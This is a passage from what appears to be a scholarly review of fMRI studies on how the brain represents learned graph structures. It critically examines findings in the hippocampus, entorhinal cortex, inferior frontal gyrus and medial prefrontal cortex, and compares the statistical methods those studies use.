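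The preregistered study by Yuksel and colleagues gives a more direct reason for caution. They repeated one of their own group's RSA experiments, which measured how similar people's brain activity patterns were when they saw the same picture twice, and how that similarity related to later memory. They tested 43 people and kept the task almost unchanged, but altered the angle of the scan slices, the voxel size and the gaps between trials. Nine of the 12 significant effects did not replicate, including the main one in the hippocampus, and three new effects appeared. Small visual differences in the display could explain the three effects that did replicate.

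Yuksel and colleagues also searched for earlier attempts to replicate RSA findings. They found only five papers that had tried with separate datasets, and none clearly replicated an effect in the hippocampus. Results from graph experiments may be more stable, because these experiments usually average over many presentations of each item, while Yuksel and colleagues compared single trials. This needs to be tested, especially in the hippocampus.

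Many studies have found repetition suppression, a weaker brain response to a picture that people have already seen. Suppression between two different pictures that are related only through a graph is a subtler effect, and the evidence for ordinary repetition suppression does not guarantee that it occurs.

### Comparing graphs of different sizes

Both RSA and repetition suppression need a predicted distance for every pair of items. To compare two graphs, the researcher must therefore know which nodes correspond. If the graphs have different numbers of nodes, there may be no such correspondence. Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues avoided this problem in *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex* by using a method called subspace generalisation.

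The method compares which voxels rise and fall together. For each graph, the data form a matrix with one row per voxel and one column per item. The researcher finds the principal components of the first graph's data, which here are combinations of voxels. The next step is to calculate how much of the second graph's variation each component explains:

$$V_{12} = \mathrm{diag}\big(C_1^{\top} A_2 A_2^{\top} C_1\big)$$

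Here $C_1$ contains the components from the first graph, strongest first, and $A_2$ contains the data from the second. If the same voxels vary together on both graphs, the first few components explain most of the variation in $A_2$. The cumulative sum of $V_{12}$ then rises steeply at first, and the area under this curve measures generalisation.

Mark and colleagues first tried the method on recordings from mice in a real and a virtual room. Grid cells that fire together in one room also do so in another, while place cells remap, and the method detected this difference. They then simulated voxels by averaging thousands of grid cells. The signal was much stronger when cells with similar firing positions were in the same voxel than when they were mixed at random. With noise added, more mixing made generalisation harder to detect, so a negative result in people could simply mean that the relevant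 cells are too well mixed within each voxel.

A positive result also needs a comparison, because voxels can vary together on any graph if they share a blood supply or both respond to attention. The comparison should test whether generalisation is greater between two graphs of the same kind than between graphs of different kinds. Mark and colleagues' design allows this because it has two hexagonal lattices and two community graphs.

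### What a test of eigenvectors would require

Most fMRI studies of graph learning test for distances rather than eigenvectors. Subspace generalisation uses eigenvectors, but these are patterns over voxels, whereas those in a spectral signature are patterns over the nodes of the graph. A region's activity could vary along the same combinations of voxels for two graphs without giving extra weight to smooth patterns over either graph.

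The mathematics for a direct test already exists. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, show that RSA and two related methods all depend on the same matrix:

$$G = \frac{1}{P}UU^{\top}$$

where U has one row per item and one column per voxel. The squared distance between items i and k is $G_{ii}+G_{kk}-2G_{ik}$, so G contains everything needed to calculate the distances. If v is an eigenvector of the graph, scaled to unit length, its strength in the code is

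$$s_v = v^{\top} G\, v$$

A code with a spectral signature would have its largest strengths $s_v$ at the smoothest non-constant eigenvectors. As with distances, the researcher would need to combine patterns from separate runs so that noise does not add to every strength. The researcher would also need to sum the strengths of equally smooth eigenvectors.

Even on a ring, finding the graph's eigenvectors in the data would not be enough to identify the code, because all codes in which similarity depends only on distance around the ring have the same eigenvectors and differ only in their strengths. For the ring of 15 nodes with two neighbours each, squaring the maximum-entropy model's factors at β = 0.30 gives the second pair of wave-shaped eigenvectors 22% of the first pair's strength and the third pair 2%. If squared pattern distances were instead proportional to link distance, the second pair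 would have about 1% of the first pair's strength and the third pair about 11%.

An ordinary RSA correlation would mostly miss this difference, because the first pair of waves dominates in both codes. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) classes RSA among the measures that give most weight to the directions with the most variance. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte describe an alternative, pattern component modelling, which calculates how probable the measured patterns are under a proposed G. Researchers could use it to fit a separate strength for each pair of waves, but they would need enough data to measure contributions at most a fifth the size of the largest.

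## Brain imaging of sequences with community structure

Most fMRI tests of the community graph check whether activity patterns are more similar, on average, for items from the same community than for items from different ones. Experimenters assign items to nodes at random, so if patterns cluster by community in this way across a group of people, the clustering must come from the sequence. But it could reflect either what people learned about the graph or the order in which they saw the items in the scanner.

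### Clustering in the frontal cortex

Schapiro and colleagues scanned people during five runs of 160 images, which alternated between random walks and Hamiltonian paths on the 15-node graph. Participants judged whether each image was rotated. The researchers ran a searchlight analysis on only the Hamiltonian paths, moving a cube of 27 voxels through the whole brain and correlating the activity patterns inside it for different pairs of images.

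Activity patterns clustered by community in the inferior frontal gyrus (IFG), on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe. There was no detectable clustering in the medial prefrontal cortex, according to a later summary in *Representations of Temporal Community Structure in Hippocampus and Precuneus Predict Inductive Reasoning Decisions* (Pudhiyidath, Morton and colleagues, 2022).

Hamiltonian paths show all five items of a community in a row, so autocorrelation in the fMRI signal could by itself make their patterns look alike. As a blog post on the analysis, *Schapiro 2013* (2013), explains, the researchers tried to avoid this problem by comparing pairs the same number of steps apart. In a reply that the blog published in *nice methods!* (2013), Schapiro added that each person saw a single Hamiltonian path, forwards and backwards, about 20 times in all. A full circuit gives these pairs:

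| Steps between the two items | Pairs within a community | Pairs between communities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |

Schapiro's group averaged the correlations in each cell of the table, then averaged the four results in each column. A plain average over all pairs would have compared items two steps apart, on average, with items three steps apart. The two-stage average makes the mean separation 2.5 steps in both columns. The blog's author suspected that some imbalance might remain, but equal weights cancel the unwanted similarity on average if it depends only on the number of steps.

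The analysis did not match pairs of items on the time between them. The gaps between images varied, so two steps could take from 3 to 11 seconds. Schapiro's group had tried also matching pairs on time, but this left so few pairs in some combinations that the estimates became much noisier. Schapiro argued that leaving time unmatched introduces no bias, which is reasonable if the gaps were unrelated to the communities.

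Pudhiyidath and colleagues raise a different concern, that patterns in the IFG might reflect the current community or an item's position in the run of items from that community, rather than the item itself. Activity in the IFG did change with position. The two-stage average controls for position. Two items k steps apart in the same community are k places apart in its run of five, while two items k steps apart in neighbouring communities hold places that differ by 5 − k. When k ranges from 1 to 4 with equal weights, the within-community and between-community averages therefore include the same differences in position.

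A signal for the current community is harder to exclude. It would stay constant for five items and then change, which would produce clustering even if the IFG had no lasting code for any individual item. To rule this out, experimenters need to show the items out of order.

### Activity that drops at the borders

Schapiro and colleagues also list fMRI adaptation, or repetition suppression, as evidence that people had learned the communities as events. If items from one community share neurons, the response should weaken as more of those items appear and recover when the walk enters a new community.

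Pudhiyidath and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in the IFG, with activity increasing as several items from the same community appeared in succession. Schapiro co-wrote the paper, so this is unlikely to be a misreading. The medial prefrontal cortex was also more active during runs of items from the same community than at the borders between communities.

In *Statistical learning of temporal community structure in the hippocampus* (2016), Schapiro, Turk-Browne and colleagues found that activity in the hippocampus similarly fell at the borders between communities, although every transition was equally probable. Activity patterns in the right anterior hippocampus also clustered by community during Hamiltonian sequences.

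The drop shows that the hippocampus responds differently at borders. But both explanations of repetition suppression from the previous section, shared neurons and expectation, predict a stronger response when an item from a new community appears, not a weaker one. Each item may reactivate others from its community, so that activity would build up during a visit to a community and fall when the sequence enters another. Measuring average activity cannot test this, because it does not show which items are active.

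Singh and Schapiro place the hippocampal effect in CA1, the subregion that learns regularities in their model. Earlier studies of simple pairs of items found that the task involved more of the hippocampus. This difference fits their model, but it comes from separate experiments that also differed in ways other than the type of structure.

### Objects shown in random order

Pudhiyidath and colleagues analysed scans in which unfamiliar, computer-generated objects appeared in no predictable order. They scanned 39 people and kept the data from 37. The graph had 21 nodes, each with six links, in three communities of seven. Each community had five interior nodes and two boundary nodes.

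Participants first saw a sequence of 1,575 objects outside the scanner, one every 1.5 seconds, and pressed a key to say whether each was rotated. They then did the same task in the scanner for six runs of about ten minutes. Each run had five blocks that followed the graph and two scrambled blocks that showed all 21 objects in random order. Pudhiyidath and colleagues estimated the brain activity pattern for each object from the scrambled blocks, and compared patterns only between different runs. This should prevent a signal for the current community, or the slow drift of the fMRI signal, from making the patterns for objects in the same community more similar.

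They searched separately in the left and right hippocampus, the left and right IFG, the medial prefrontal cortex and the grey matter as a whole. Only the right anterior hippocampus had a significant cluster of voxels where patterns were more similar within communities than between them. The statistical correction applied only within each search, so with six searches the chance of at least one false positive could be about one in four. But Schapiro's group had already found clustering in the same part of the hippocampus, which makes a false positive less likely.

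The hippocampus therefore seems to respond to individual objects in a way that reflects their community, even when the objects appear in random order. This response could still involve prediction, because seeing an object could bring to mind the objects that used to follow it, and objects from the same community mostly had the same successors.

### Inferring that objects share properties

After the scan, participants arranged the 21 objects on a grid according to their experience of the objects. They put objects from the same community closer together than objects from different communities (d = 0.85, where d is the average effect divided by its standard deviation). The task most relevant to the form of the code was a test of inference. Participants read that one object, the cue, lived in a forest, desert or ocean, and chose which of two other objects lived there too. Only one of the two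 was from the cue's community. There was no correct answer, and participants received no feedback.

The table shows how strongly people preferred the object from the cue's community. It also gives each choice's distance from the cue in the plane of the graph's two smoothest eigenvectors, scaled so that their largest value is 1. These distances are calculated from the graph.

| Cue | Choice from the same community | Choice from another community | Preference for the same community (d) | Distance to same / other choice |
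|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior object | Linked to cue | Not linked | 0.65 | 0 / 1.73 |
| Boundary object | Linked to cue | Linked to cue | None | 0.22 / 1.30 |
| Boundary object | Not linked | Not linked | 0.87 | 0.28 / 1.52 |

A code made only of the two smoothest eigenvectors predicts a clear preference in all three rows, and so does a simple community label. Both predictions are wrong for the middle row, where people had seen each choice directly before or after the cue and showed no preference. People therefore remembered individual links between communities, which the smoothest eigenvectors barely capture. They had also learned something beyond individual links, because they showed a preference in the bottom row, where neither choice was linked to the cue.

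Pudhiyidath and colleagues fitted three models to these choices. A successor representation underestimated the preference when neither choice was linked to the cue. A model that stored only community labels predicted the same preference on all trials. A hybrid of the two fitted best, with an Akaike information criterion (AIC, lower is better) of 2,698, compared with 2,707 for the label model and 2,717 for the successor representation.

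The hybrid relied entirely on community labels when neither choice was linked to the cue, and mostly on the successor representation otherwise. Pudhiyidath and colleagues concluded that people use direct experience where they have it and abstract knowledge of the communities otherwise. This is plausible, but the hybrid had a separate weight for each type of trial. With five free parameters and three types of trial, it was almost certain to fit the three average preferences. The comparison also omitted a spectral code, so the "abstract knowledge" could be a smooth code instead of a label.

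### Links between brain patterns and inference

People differed in how strongly their brain patterns clustered and in how strongly the communities influenced their choices. Pudhiyidath and colleagues looked for brain regions where the two were related. Overall preference for the cue's community correlated with clustering in the left precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. Tighter grouping on the grid correlated with clustering in the left perirhinal cortex, a region of the temporal lobe involved in recognising objects.

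The same search found no relation between overall preference and clustering in the hippocampus. A relation appeared only when the researchers analysed the three types of trial in a single regression. People with stronger hippocampal clustering had a stronger preference on trials where neither choice was linked to the cue (95% interval for the slope 0.001 to 0.022). People with stronger clustering in the precuneus had a stronger preference on trials where both choices were linked to the cue (0.001 to 0.032).

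Pudhiyidath and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus supports inference from abstract communities, while the precuneus supports inference from detailed memory of the sequence. The evidence for this division is weak, because the two intervals behind it only narrowly exclude zero, the other seven include it, and each person had only six trials of each of these types.

The researchers had selected the precuneus cluster because it correlated with overall preference, so it was likely to correlate with preference on at least one type of trial. Its estimated slope was about as large for trials with an interior cue (−0.001 to 0.044), so the data do not show that the relation is specific to trials where both choices were linked. The correlations also can't show that clustering causes people to make these inferences.

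### How the graph affects the code for each shape

*Network structure influences the strength of learned neural representations* (Kahn, Szymula and colleagues, 2023 preprint; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) examines whether the graph changes how distinctly the brain represents each item. In the study, 16 people learned the 15-node community graph and 15 learned a ring lattice. Each node had an abstract shape and a combination of one or two keys. The experimenters assigned shapes and keys independently to separate the brain's response to a shape from its response to a movement.

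On the first day, participants practised with the keys marked on the screen. On the second, they saw only the shapes and had two seconds to press the right keys from memory. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 96% that day. The researchers trained a classifier on seven of the day's eight runs and used it to identify the shape on each trial of the remaining run. Guessing would be correct 6.7% of the time.

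The classifier did better than chance for every participant in the lateral occipital cortex, a visual region that responds to the shape of objects. The preprint gives these differences between the graphs in that region:

- **Classification accuracy:** It was 5.3 percentage points higher for the community graph after controlling for response time (95% interval 0.2 to 10.4).
- **Distance between shapes:** Patterns for different shapes were farther apart for people who learned the community graph (t = 3.04, p = 0.005), a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations.
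- **Consistency:** Patterns for the same shape differed less between runs (t = 3.60, p < 0.002), by about 1.3 standard deviations.
- **Dimensionality:** It was higher for the community graph. The researchers measured it as the share of all ways of dividing the shapes into two groups that a classifier could reproduce.

Noise alone would not explain this combination, because it can make different shapes seem farther apart but should also make repetitions of the same shape less alike. A general difference in attention or scan quality between the two groups is also an unlikely explanation, because the graph did not affect classification in the postcentral gyrus, where the patterns reflected finger movements. However, with 31 people, a difference between the groups had to be at least 0.7 standard deviations to reach significance, so the published effects probably overestimate the true ones.

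The higher dimensionality is compatible with a spectral signature, even though the two smoothest eigenvectors span only a plane. A region that identifies shapes must also represent their visual differences, so it could hold a weak graph code alongside a high-dimensional visual one.

The greater average distance between shapes is compatible with clustering, because 75 of the 105 pairs are from different communities. If the communities moved apart, the average distance would grow even if the shapes within each community became no easier to distinguish. Reporting the distances within and between communities separately would show whether this happened. However, moving three groups apart adds at most two dimensions and would not make repetitions of a shape more consistent.

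Kahn and colleagues also tested whether the clearer brain patterns helped people tell the shapes apart. A new group learned the same shapes on one of the two graphs. They distinguished shapes faster when those shapes had more distant patterns in the lateral occipital cortex, but the type of graph made no significant difference to their speed. The benefit in the brain data may have little effect on perception, or the behavioural test may have been too insensitive to detect an effect.

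### Eigenvectors, labels and shared context

A spectral code and a community label make different predictions for the 21-node graph only at the borders between communities, as on the 15-node graph. In the plane of the smoothest eigenvectors, boundary objects linked across a border are 1.30 apart, compared with 1.73 for interior objects from different communities.

The contrast used by Pudhiyidath and colleagues could not reveal this difference because it averages over all 147 pairs from different communities, only three of which are linked. Schapiro's analysis also averaged linked and unlinked pairs. A test of only the linked pairs would be noisy, but a spectral code also predicts that boundary objects in general are closer to other communities than interior objects are, and 72 of the 147 pairs include at least one boundary object.

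Shared temporal context is another possible explanation. Objects from the same community appeared near the same other objects, and the brain may have associated each object with a trace of what came before it. The scrambled blocks rule out a trace left by the current sequence, but not one that people stored during training and recalled when they saw the object. Because an undirected random walk has the same statistics forwards and backwards, the context account and the successor representation predict nearly the same patterns.

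Pudhiyidath and colleagues propose using a graph with one-way links to separate the two. They suggest testing whether people extend a property to the objects that usually came before the cue, to those that usually followed it, or to both. The same design could test whether brain patterns are similar for objects that share predecessors or for those that share successors.

The ring lattice has no communities, so a region with a spectral code should show patterns that become gradually less similar with distance around the ring. Kahn and colleagues arranged the dissimilarities between patterns by graph node and looked for regions where the arrangement was similar across participants. They found none, although the same kind of search found visual regions when they arranged the data by shape and motor regions when they arranged it by movement.

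The researchers suggest that people may encode the graph differently because each person experiences a different walk. But the search looked for any shared arrangement, which makes it less sensitive than a test for a specific one, such as distance around the ring. It is evidence against a strong and widely shared graph code, but it could have missed a weak one.

### Disagreement about the region

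| Study | Order of items in the analysed scans | Where patterns reflected the communities |
|---|---|---|
| Schapiro and colleagues, 2013 | Hamiltonian paths | IFG, but not medial prefrontal cortex |
| Schapiro's hippocampal study, 2016 | Hamiltonian paths | Right anterior hippocampus |
| Pudhiyidath and colleagues, 2022 | Random order | Right anterior hippocampus, but not IFG or medial prefrontal cortex |
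| Kahn and colleagues, 2023 | Random walks and Hamiltonian paths | No region with a shared graph-based arrangement |

The most consistent finding is that activity in the right anterior hippocampus clusters by community, although the two studies that report it share an author. *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries* also reports greater similarity within communities, but it used scalp electrodes, which are poorly suited to locating a signal deep in the brain.

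Time since learning may explain some of the disagreement. *Incidental learning of predictive temporal context within cortical representations of visual shape* reviews evidence that the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, is most involved early in learning and less involved later, particularly after memories have had time to consolidate. Pudhiyidath and colleagues scanned people soon after their first exposure, whereas Kahn's group analysed scans from the second day. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Garvert and colleagues also scanned people a day after training and reported a graph-based map in the hippocampal-entorhinal region.

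For the IFG, the most obvious difference is the order of the items. Patterns in the IFG clustered when the items of a community appeared in a row but not when they appeared in random order, as we would expect if the IFG tracked the current community. However, the negative result comes from different people, a larger graph and only 12 scrambled presentations of each object. The data from Pudhiyidath and colleagues would allow a better comparison, because the same people also saw blocks that followed the graph. The case for a signal of the current community would be much stronger if IFG patterns clustered across runs in those blocks but not in the scrambled ones, after matching the number of presentations.

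## Brain imaging of graph distance and of structure shared between graphs

When a brain region's responses cluster by community, the region is separating groups of items, but a simple label for each group could produce the same result. Garvert and colleagues looked for a response that changes gradually with distance on a single graph. Two later studies, one by Mark and colleagues and one by Baram and colleagues, asked whether the brain reuses its representation when people learn a second graph with the same kind of structure. Timothy Behrens is an author of all three papers, so the studies are not fully independent of one another.

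### A graded response in the entorhinal cortex

Garvert and colleagues showed 23 people a sequence of about 1,600 images of 12 objects. Participants learned which of two buttons to press when an object appeared in its normal or mirrored orientation. The instructions did not mention any order, and when the researchers asked after the scan, no participant knew that a structure had generated the sequence. The study had no recognition test, and people sometimes recognise what they cannot describe, so their answers show only that they could not report the graph.

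The sequence was a random walk, restricted so that at least three other objects came between two appearances of the same object. This removed the quick repeats that complicate the response-time experiments. It also meant that people never saw the walk go from one object to another and straight back.

In the scanner the next day, participants viewed seven of the objects and occasionally had to report whether the previous object had carried a small grey patch. Their response speed did not depend on how far apart successive objects were on the graph (p = 0.49), so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the brain responses.

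In the entorhinal cortex on both sides of the brain, the response to an object grew with its link distance from the previous object, which means that repetition suppression weakened with distance. The two independent comparisons described earlier, which test whether the effect is graded, were both significant (p = 0.03).

At the location from the earlier navigation study, the response also increased with distance (p = 0.0003), although the step from one link to two was not significant (p = 0.11). When the response was averaged over the entorhinal cortex and the neighbouring subiculum, both steps were significant, but only just (p = 0.03 and 0.04). The overall trend is therefore much better established than the exact shape of the curve.

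Multidimensional scaling of the responses at the navigation location recovered the graph. Distances on the resulting map correlated with link distances at 0.65 (p = 0.003), and at 0.58 when the researchers used the larger anatomical region (p = 0.008). No links crossed on the map, but this adds little evidence, because about 13% of random graphs drawn on the same points have no crossings.

By chance, each person also saw some transitions more often in one direction than in the other. Garvert and colleagues calculated distances from these counts in two ways, keeping the two directions separate or averaging them. In a regression with both measures, only the averaged one significantly predicted the response (p = 0.01, compared with p = 0.11 for the directional one). A learning rule that strengthens associations in both directions would produce this result, whereas learning strictly to predict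 future objects should preserve the asymmetry. However, the two measures are closely related and the imbalances were accidental, so a sequence that deliberately favoured one direction would be a better test.

### Communicability and the largest eigenvalue

Garvert and colleagues argue that a weighted sum of future states explains their data better than distance in a flat drawing of the graph. They mainly used exponential communicability, because it has no free parameter, and repeated the analysis with $(I-\gamma W)^{-1}$, which they call the successor representation. This is the Katz measure from earlier, a sum of powers of the adjacency matrix W, with γ in place of a.

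The paper introduces γ as a discount factor below 1. That condition is enough for the sum to converge with powers of a transition matrix, but with powers of W, γ must be below 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of W. The seven objects in the scanner had seven links between them, an average of two per object, so λ is at least 2 and γ must be below 0.5. The researchers set γ using a conventional factor of 0.85, which must mean 0.85/λ, because 0.85λ would be at least 1.7 and the sum would diverge.

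The nodes of this graph have unequal numbers of links, so Katz communicability is not equivalent to the successor representation. Both measures also include routes that go back and forth along one link, which the training sequence ruled out. A learner who predicted that sequence accurately would therefore have a code that matches neither formula exactly.

Judged by peak t-values, the entorhinal response followed communicability (5.5 on the left and 5.8 on the right) more closely than link distance (4.4 and 4.8) or the supposed successor representation (4.8 and 4.7). These values come from separate analyses, so comparing them is not a formal test between models. Garvert and colleagues entered only one rival, Euclidean distance, into the same brain analysis as communicability. Communicability still explained part of the signal in the left hippocampal formation (p = 0.006). Because that analysis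 did not include link distance, we do not know whether the brain data favour communicability over it.

The behavioural analysis did include all three measures together. Another 26 people had the same training and judged the orientation of the seven objects the next day. They saw every possible transition 30 times, in an order that no longer followed the graph. They responded more slowly to an object when it had low communicability with the one before it (p = 0.01), while link distance (p = 0.69) and Euclidean distance (p = 0.40) had no significant additional effect.

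Garvert and colleagues take this to mean that response times follow communicability and not link distance. The regression supports a narrower conclusion, because communicability falls as link distance rises. The two measures therefore share most of their variation, and the coefficient for link distance reflects only the part that communicability does not account for. Still, this is some of the best behavioural evidence that people are sensitive to the number of routes between items as well as the length of the shortest one. The test took place a day after training and all transitions in it were equally common, which rules out most effects of recent exposure.

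A spectral code predicts sensitivity to many routes, but communicability is computed from all of the graph's eigenvectors. To show a spectral signature, Garvert and colleagues would have had to test whether the smoothest few eigenvectors alone predict the responses as well as communicability does.

### Lattices of different sizes

A code for one set of objects is of limited use if people have to rebuild it for every new set, so Mark and colleagues looked for a representation that carries over. Each participant learned two hexagonal lattices, with 36 and 42 nodes, and two community graphs, with 35 and 42. The two graphs of each type differed too much in size for their nodes to correspond. A hexagonal lattice is a flat sheet of nodes in which each node away from the edge has six neighbours. The community graphs had groups of seven nodes arranged in a ring.

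The smaller lattice and the smaller community graph used one set of images, and the two larger graphs used another. A region sensitive only to the images would respond similarly to a lattice and a community graph with the same images, while a region sensitive to structure would respond similarly to the two lattices.

Mark and colleagues trained 60 people in pairs, scanned the better learner of each pair, and analysed data from 28 of the 34 people they scanned. These participants spent two days on the lattices and then two on the community graphs. They saw only pairs of neighbouring images, but by the end they could usually judge which of two more distant images was closer to a third, although some were still near chance. Twenty-six noticed that the community graphs contained groups, but they did not describe the layout of the lattices.

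In the scanner, participants saw quick sequences of three neighbouring images, with ten sequences for each graph, in random order. The researchers applied subspace generalisation, described earlier, to every group of 100 neighbouring voxels, testing how well components from one graph explained activity on another. As a check, they showed that the method could detect repeated image sequences in the lateral occipital cortex, a visual region.

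In the right entorhinal cortex, components from the lattices explained activity on the lattices better than components from the community graphs did (t = 4.2, corrected p < 0.01). The same comparison was significant in a region the group had identified in an earlier study of reward learning (p < 0.001). Mark and colleagues conclude that the entorhinal cortex uses the same low-dimensional patterns for lattices of different sizes, much as grid cells keep their relations to one another when an animal enters a new room. Editors at *eLife*, which published the paper, called the evidence convincing.

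The comparison does not fully establish that conclusion, because it averages over four combinations of lattices. Two compare the large lattice with the small one, but the other two compare a lattice with itself in a different scanner run, so the images are the same as well as the structure. The average could therefore be positive even if each lattice had its own stable pattern and the two patterns were unrelated. Testing only pairs of different lattices would rule this out.

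Mark and colleagues found no evidence that entorhinal patterns carried over from one community graph to the other. But the patterns were not consistent even when the same community graph appeared in two runs, so this null result is weak evidence about generalisation. The inconsistency also weakens the lattice result, which relied on a comparison with components from the community graphs. Components estimated from inconsistent data explain little of any data, so they are easy to outperform.

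The researchers suggest that their stimuli may have hidden the community code. If the brain records only whether an image connects two communities, the activity of the relevant voxels would hardly have varied, because at least two of the three images in every sequence did not connect communities.

### What the reviewers questioned

The reviews that *eLife* published alongside Mark and colleagues' paper raise several further concerns:

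- **Training order:** Everyone learned the lattices first. The community graphs then reused the same images, so participants may have had to find some way to keep the new associations apart from the old ones. Mark and colleagues chose this order because learning a community graph first changes how people approach later graphs.
- **Practice:** One reviewer pointed to a difference in experience with the two kinds of graph. Participants refreshed each lattice twice before the scan and each community graph once. But training blocks on community graphs had 180 steps and those on lattices only 120, so the imbalance did not all run in one direction.
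- **Size of the region:** The effect was not significant when the researchers analysed the entorhinal cortex as a whole. They replied that averaging over thousands of voxels would bury a local signal.
- **Choice of method:** A simpler comparison of how voxels vary together gave a weaker effect in the same region (t = 3.8 to 3.9), which did not survive correction for multiple tests.
- **Behaviour:** The strength of the entorhinal effect did not correlate with how well people performed.

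The lack of a link to behaviour is a minor weakness in a sample of 28 people, all selected for learning well. The result for the whole region matters more, because it means the finding depends on a small cluster of voxels. The best response to that concern is the result in the region from the reward-learning study, because Mark and colleagues did not use the new data to choose that region.

There was a hint that the community graphs shared patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex. The effect was significant only with a one-sided test (t = 1.79, two-sided p of about 0.08), and the researchers call it weak.

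These results do not establish that the shared patterns are the smoothest eigenvectors of the lattice. The design makes this harder to determine because each measurement combines the response to three neighbouring images, and averaging over neighbours suppresses patterns that vary rapidly across a graph. The measured activity would therefore look smoother than the underlying code, whatever that code was.

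### Two graphs with identical links

Baram and colleagues instead used two graphs with exactly the same structure of 17 nodes and 24 links. The same 17 objects appeared on both graphs but in different positions, so two objects that were close on one graph could be far apart on the other. A red or blue background showed participants which graph applied.

The 23 participants trained at home for three days. Nobody told them that the objects formed a graph, but the tasks made its links much more obvious than Garvert's tasks did. People memorised pairs of objects, moved from one associated object to the next to reach a target, and judged which of two objects was fewer steps away. They had their first scan on the fourth day, and 22 returned for a second between one day and a week later.

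In the scanner the background changed often, and participants occasionally chose which of two objects was closer to the one they had just seen. They chose correctly about 79% of the time in the first session and improved in the second. Distances on the relevant graph had roughly ten times as much influence on these choices as distances on the other graph, which still had a small effect.

The researchers first looked at trials where the background stayed the same. A cluster in the left medial temporal lobe responded more strongly when the current and previous objects were farther apart, as measured by their average distance across the two graphs (p = 0.03 after correction within the entorhinal cortex and subiculum). The brain apparently kept track of both graphs, even though only one was useful at any moment.

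When Baram and colleagues analysed the graphs and sessions separately, the signal for the relevant graph was clear in the first session but absent in the second (t = 0.09), even as people were getting better at the task. The signal for the irrelevant graph was present in both sessions. No direct comparison between these four results was significant after correction, so the apparent disappearance of the relevant graph's signal may be noise. Without the visually confounded comparisons described earlier, the RSA evidence for the same region was only a trend.

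Baram and colleagues favour the possibility that the hippocampus maintains several sets of relations in parallel and the task determines which of them guides behaviour. That would explain how the irrelevant graph could have a strong signal but little effect on choices, though not why the relevant graph's signal should fade.

### A map without its objects

The more important test used trials on which the background changed. If a bed on the red graph was followed by a ring on the blue one, for example, the researchers calculated the distance between the bed's position on the red graph and the ring's position on the blue graph, using the structure that both graphs share. Only a region that represents positions separately from the objects in them should respond according to this distance.

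The effect did appear in the medial prefrontal cortex, where it survived whole-brain correction over both sessions (p = 0.003). This is a stricter standard than any of the three studies applied to its entorhinal results. The effect was stronger in the second session than in the first (p = 0.02), and it also increased in a prefrontal region where an earlier study had reported grid-like signals (p = 0.03).

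RSA showed a similar increase between sessions (p = 0.005). The visual confound that weakened the medial temporal result is less of a concern here, because this analysis compared patterns only across the two graphs, which placed the objects differently. But for the reasons given earlier, the RSA result does not count as a replication of the suppression result.

A simpler code could produce at least the suppression result. On an irregular graph, the more central nodes are closer on average to the other nodes. If the medial prefrontal cortex responded less to objects in central positions, its response would correlate with distance regardless of the previous object. This would happen on both graphs, so it would look like a map that doesn't depend on the objects. Garvert and colleagues subtracted the average response to each object. Baram and colleagues did not do this in their main analysis,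 although it would be straightforward.

### Consolidation or practice

Baram and colleagues attribute the change between sessions to consolidation, the gradual reorganisation of memories after learning. This is plausible because, in rodents, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex at first reflects the sensory details of particular associations and later reflects features that several associations share. Theories of consolidation predict such a change because they propose that the cortex slowly extracts what separate experiences have in common.

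Garvert's results fit the same account. A day after training, the entorhinal cortex represented the graph, but there was no clear map in the frontal cortex. However, the lack of a clear frontal map could also be because participants did not know about the structure and had no use for it.

Practice, as well as time, could explain the change between Baram's two scans. The researchers say that the map developed without further training, but the first scan itself gave participants practice, with 544 presentations of the objects, frequent switches between the graphs and 68 paid decisions about distance. Participants had worked on both graphs together only on the last day of training, so the scan may have been their most intensive experience of comparing the two. In that case, noticing that the graphs had the same structure would depend on practice rather than on the days that followed.

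An experiment could separate these explanations by scanning one group twice on the same day and another group a week apart. The existing data allow a weaker test because the delay varied between participants. If consolidation is the cause, the increase should be larger in people who returned after six days than in people who returned after one. With 22 participants, the correlation between delay and increase would have to be strong to be detectable.

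### The conflict over the entorhinal cortex

Baram and colleagues found no map shared between graphs in the entorhinal cortex, which is where Mark and colleagues reported one. The two tests were very different:

| | Mark and colleagues | Baram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 22 |
| Graphs | Hexagonal lattices of 36 and 42 nodes, with community graphs as controls | Two irregular graphs of 17 nodes with identical links |
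| Measure | Shared patterns of variation between voxels | Suppression by distance between matched positions |
| Area tested | Groups of 100 voxels within the entorhinal cortex | The entorhinal cortex as a whole |
| Comparison | Lattices against community graphs | Second scan against first |
| Result | t = 4.2, corrected p < 0.01 | t = 0.84, p = 0.20 |

The last comparison found no detectable increase in an entorhinal signal between the scans. This does not rule out a shared map that was already present in the first scan and stayed the same. The search for an effect across both scans covered the whole brain, with a threshold that a small entorhinal cluster could easily fail to reach.

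The two studies' results also agree more closely than their conclusions suggest, because Mark and colleagues too found nothing significant when they analysed the entorhinal cortex as a whole. The signal loss described earlier would affect an average over the region more than a search for its best voxels.

Even with perfect data, Mark's method could detect structure shared between graphs in the entorhinal cortex while Baram's method missed it. Grid cells that fire together in one room also fire together in the next, but their patterns shift and rotate as a group, so each cell fires in different places. If the entorhinal cortex represents abstract graphs in this way, voxels would keep varying together, as Mark's method requires, but the node that activates a given set of cells would change from one graph to the next. Baram's method would then find no relation, because it depends on matching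 nodes having matching activity. By the same reasoning, the prefrontal map, if it is real, seems to be tied to specific positions in a way that grid cells are not.

The shape of the graphs may matter as well. The evidence for shared entorhinal patterns comes only from lattices, which resemble physical space. Garvert's irregular graph also produced an entorhinal signal, but that study used a single graph, so it could not test whether anything carried over to another.

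Mark and colleagues offer a psychological explanation, that the medial temporal lobe handles structure people have learned without noticing and the prefrontal cortex handles structure they use deliberately. This fits Garvert's study, which found no frontal map, and Baram's, which found one. It fits Mark's lattices less well, because participants had practised navigating on them for two days and were certainly using the layout, even though they could not describe it.

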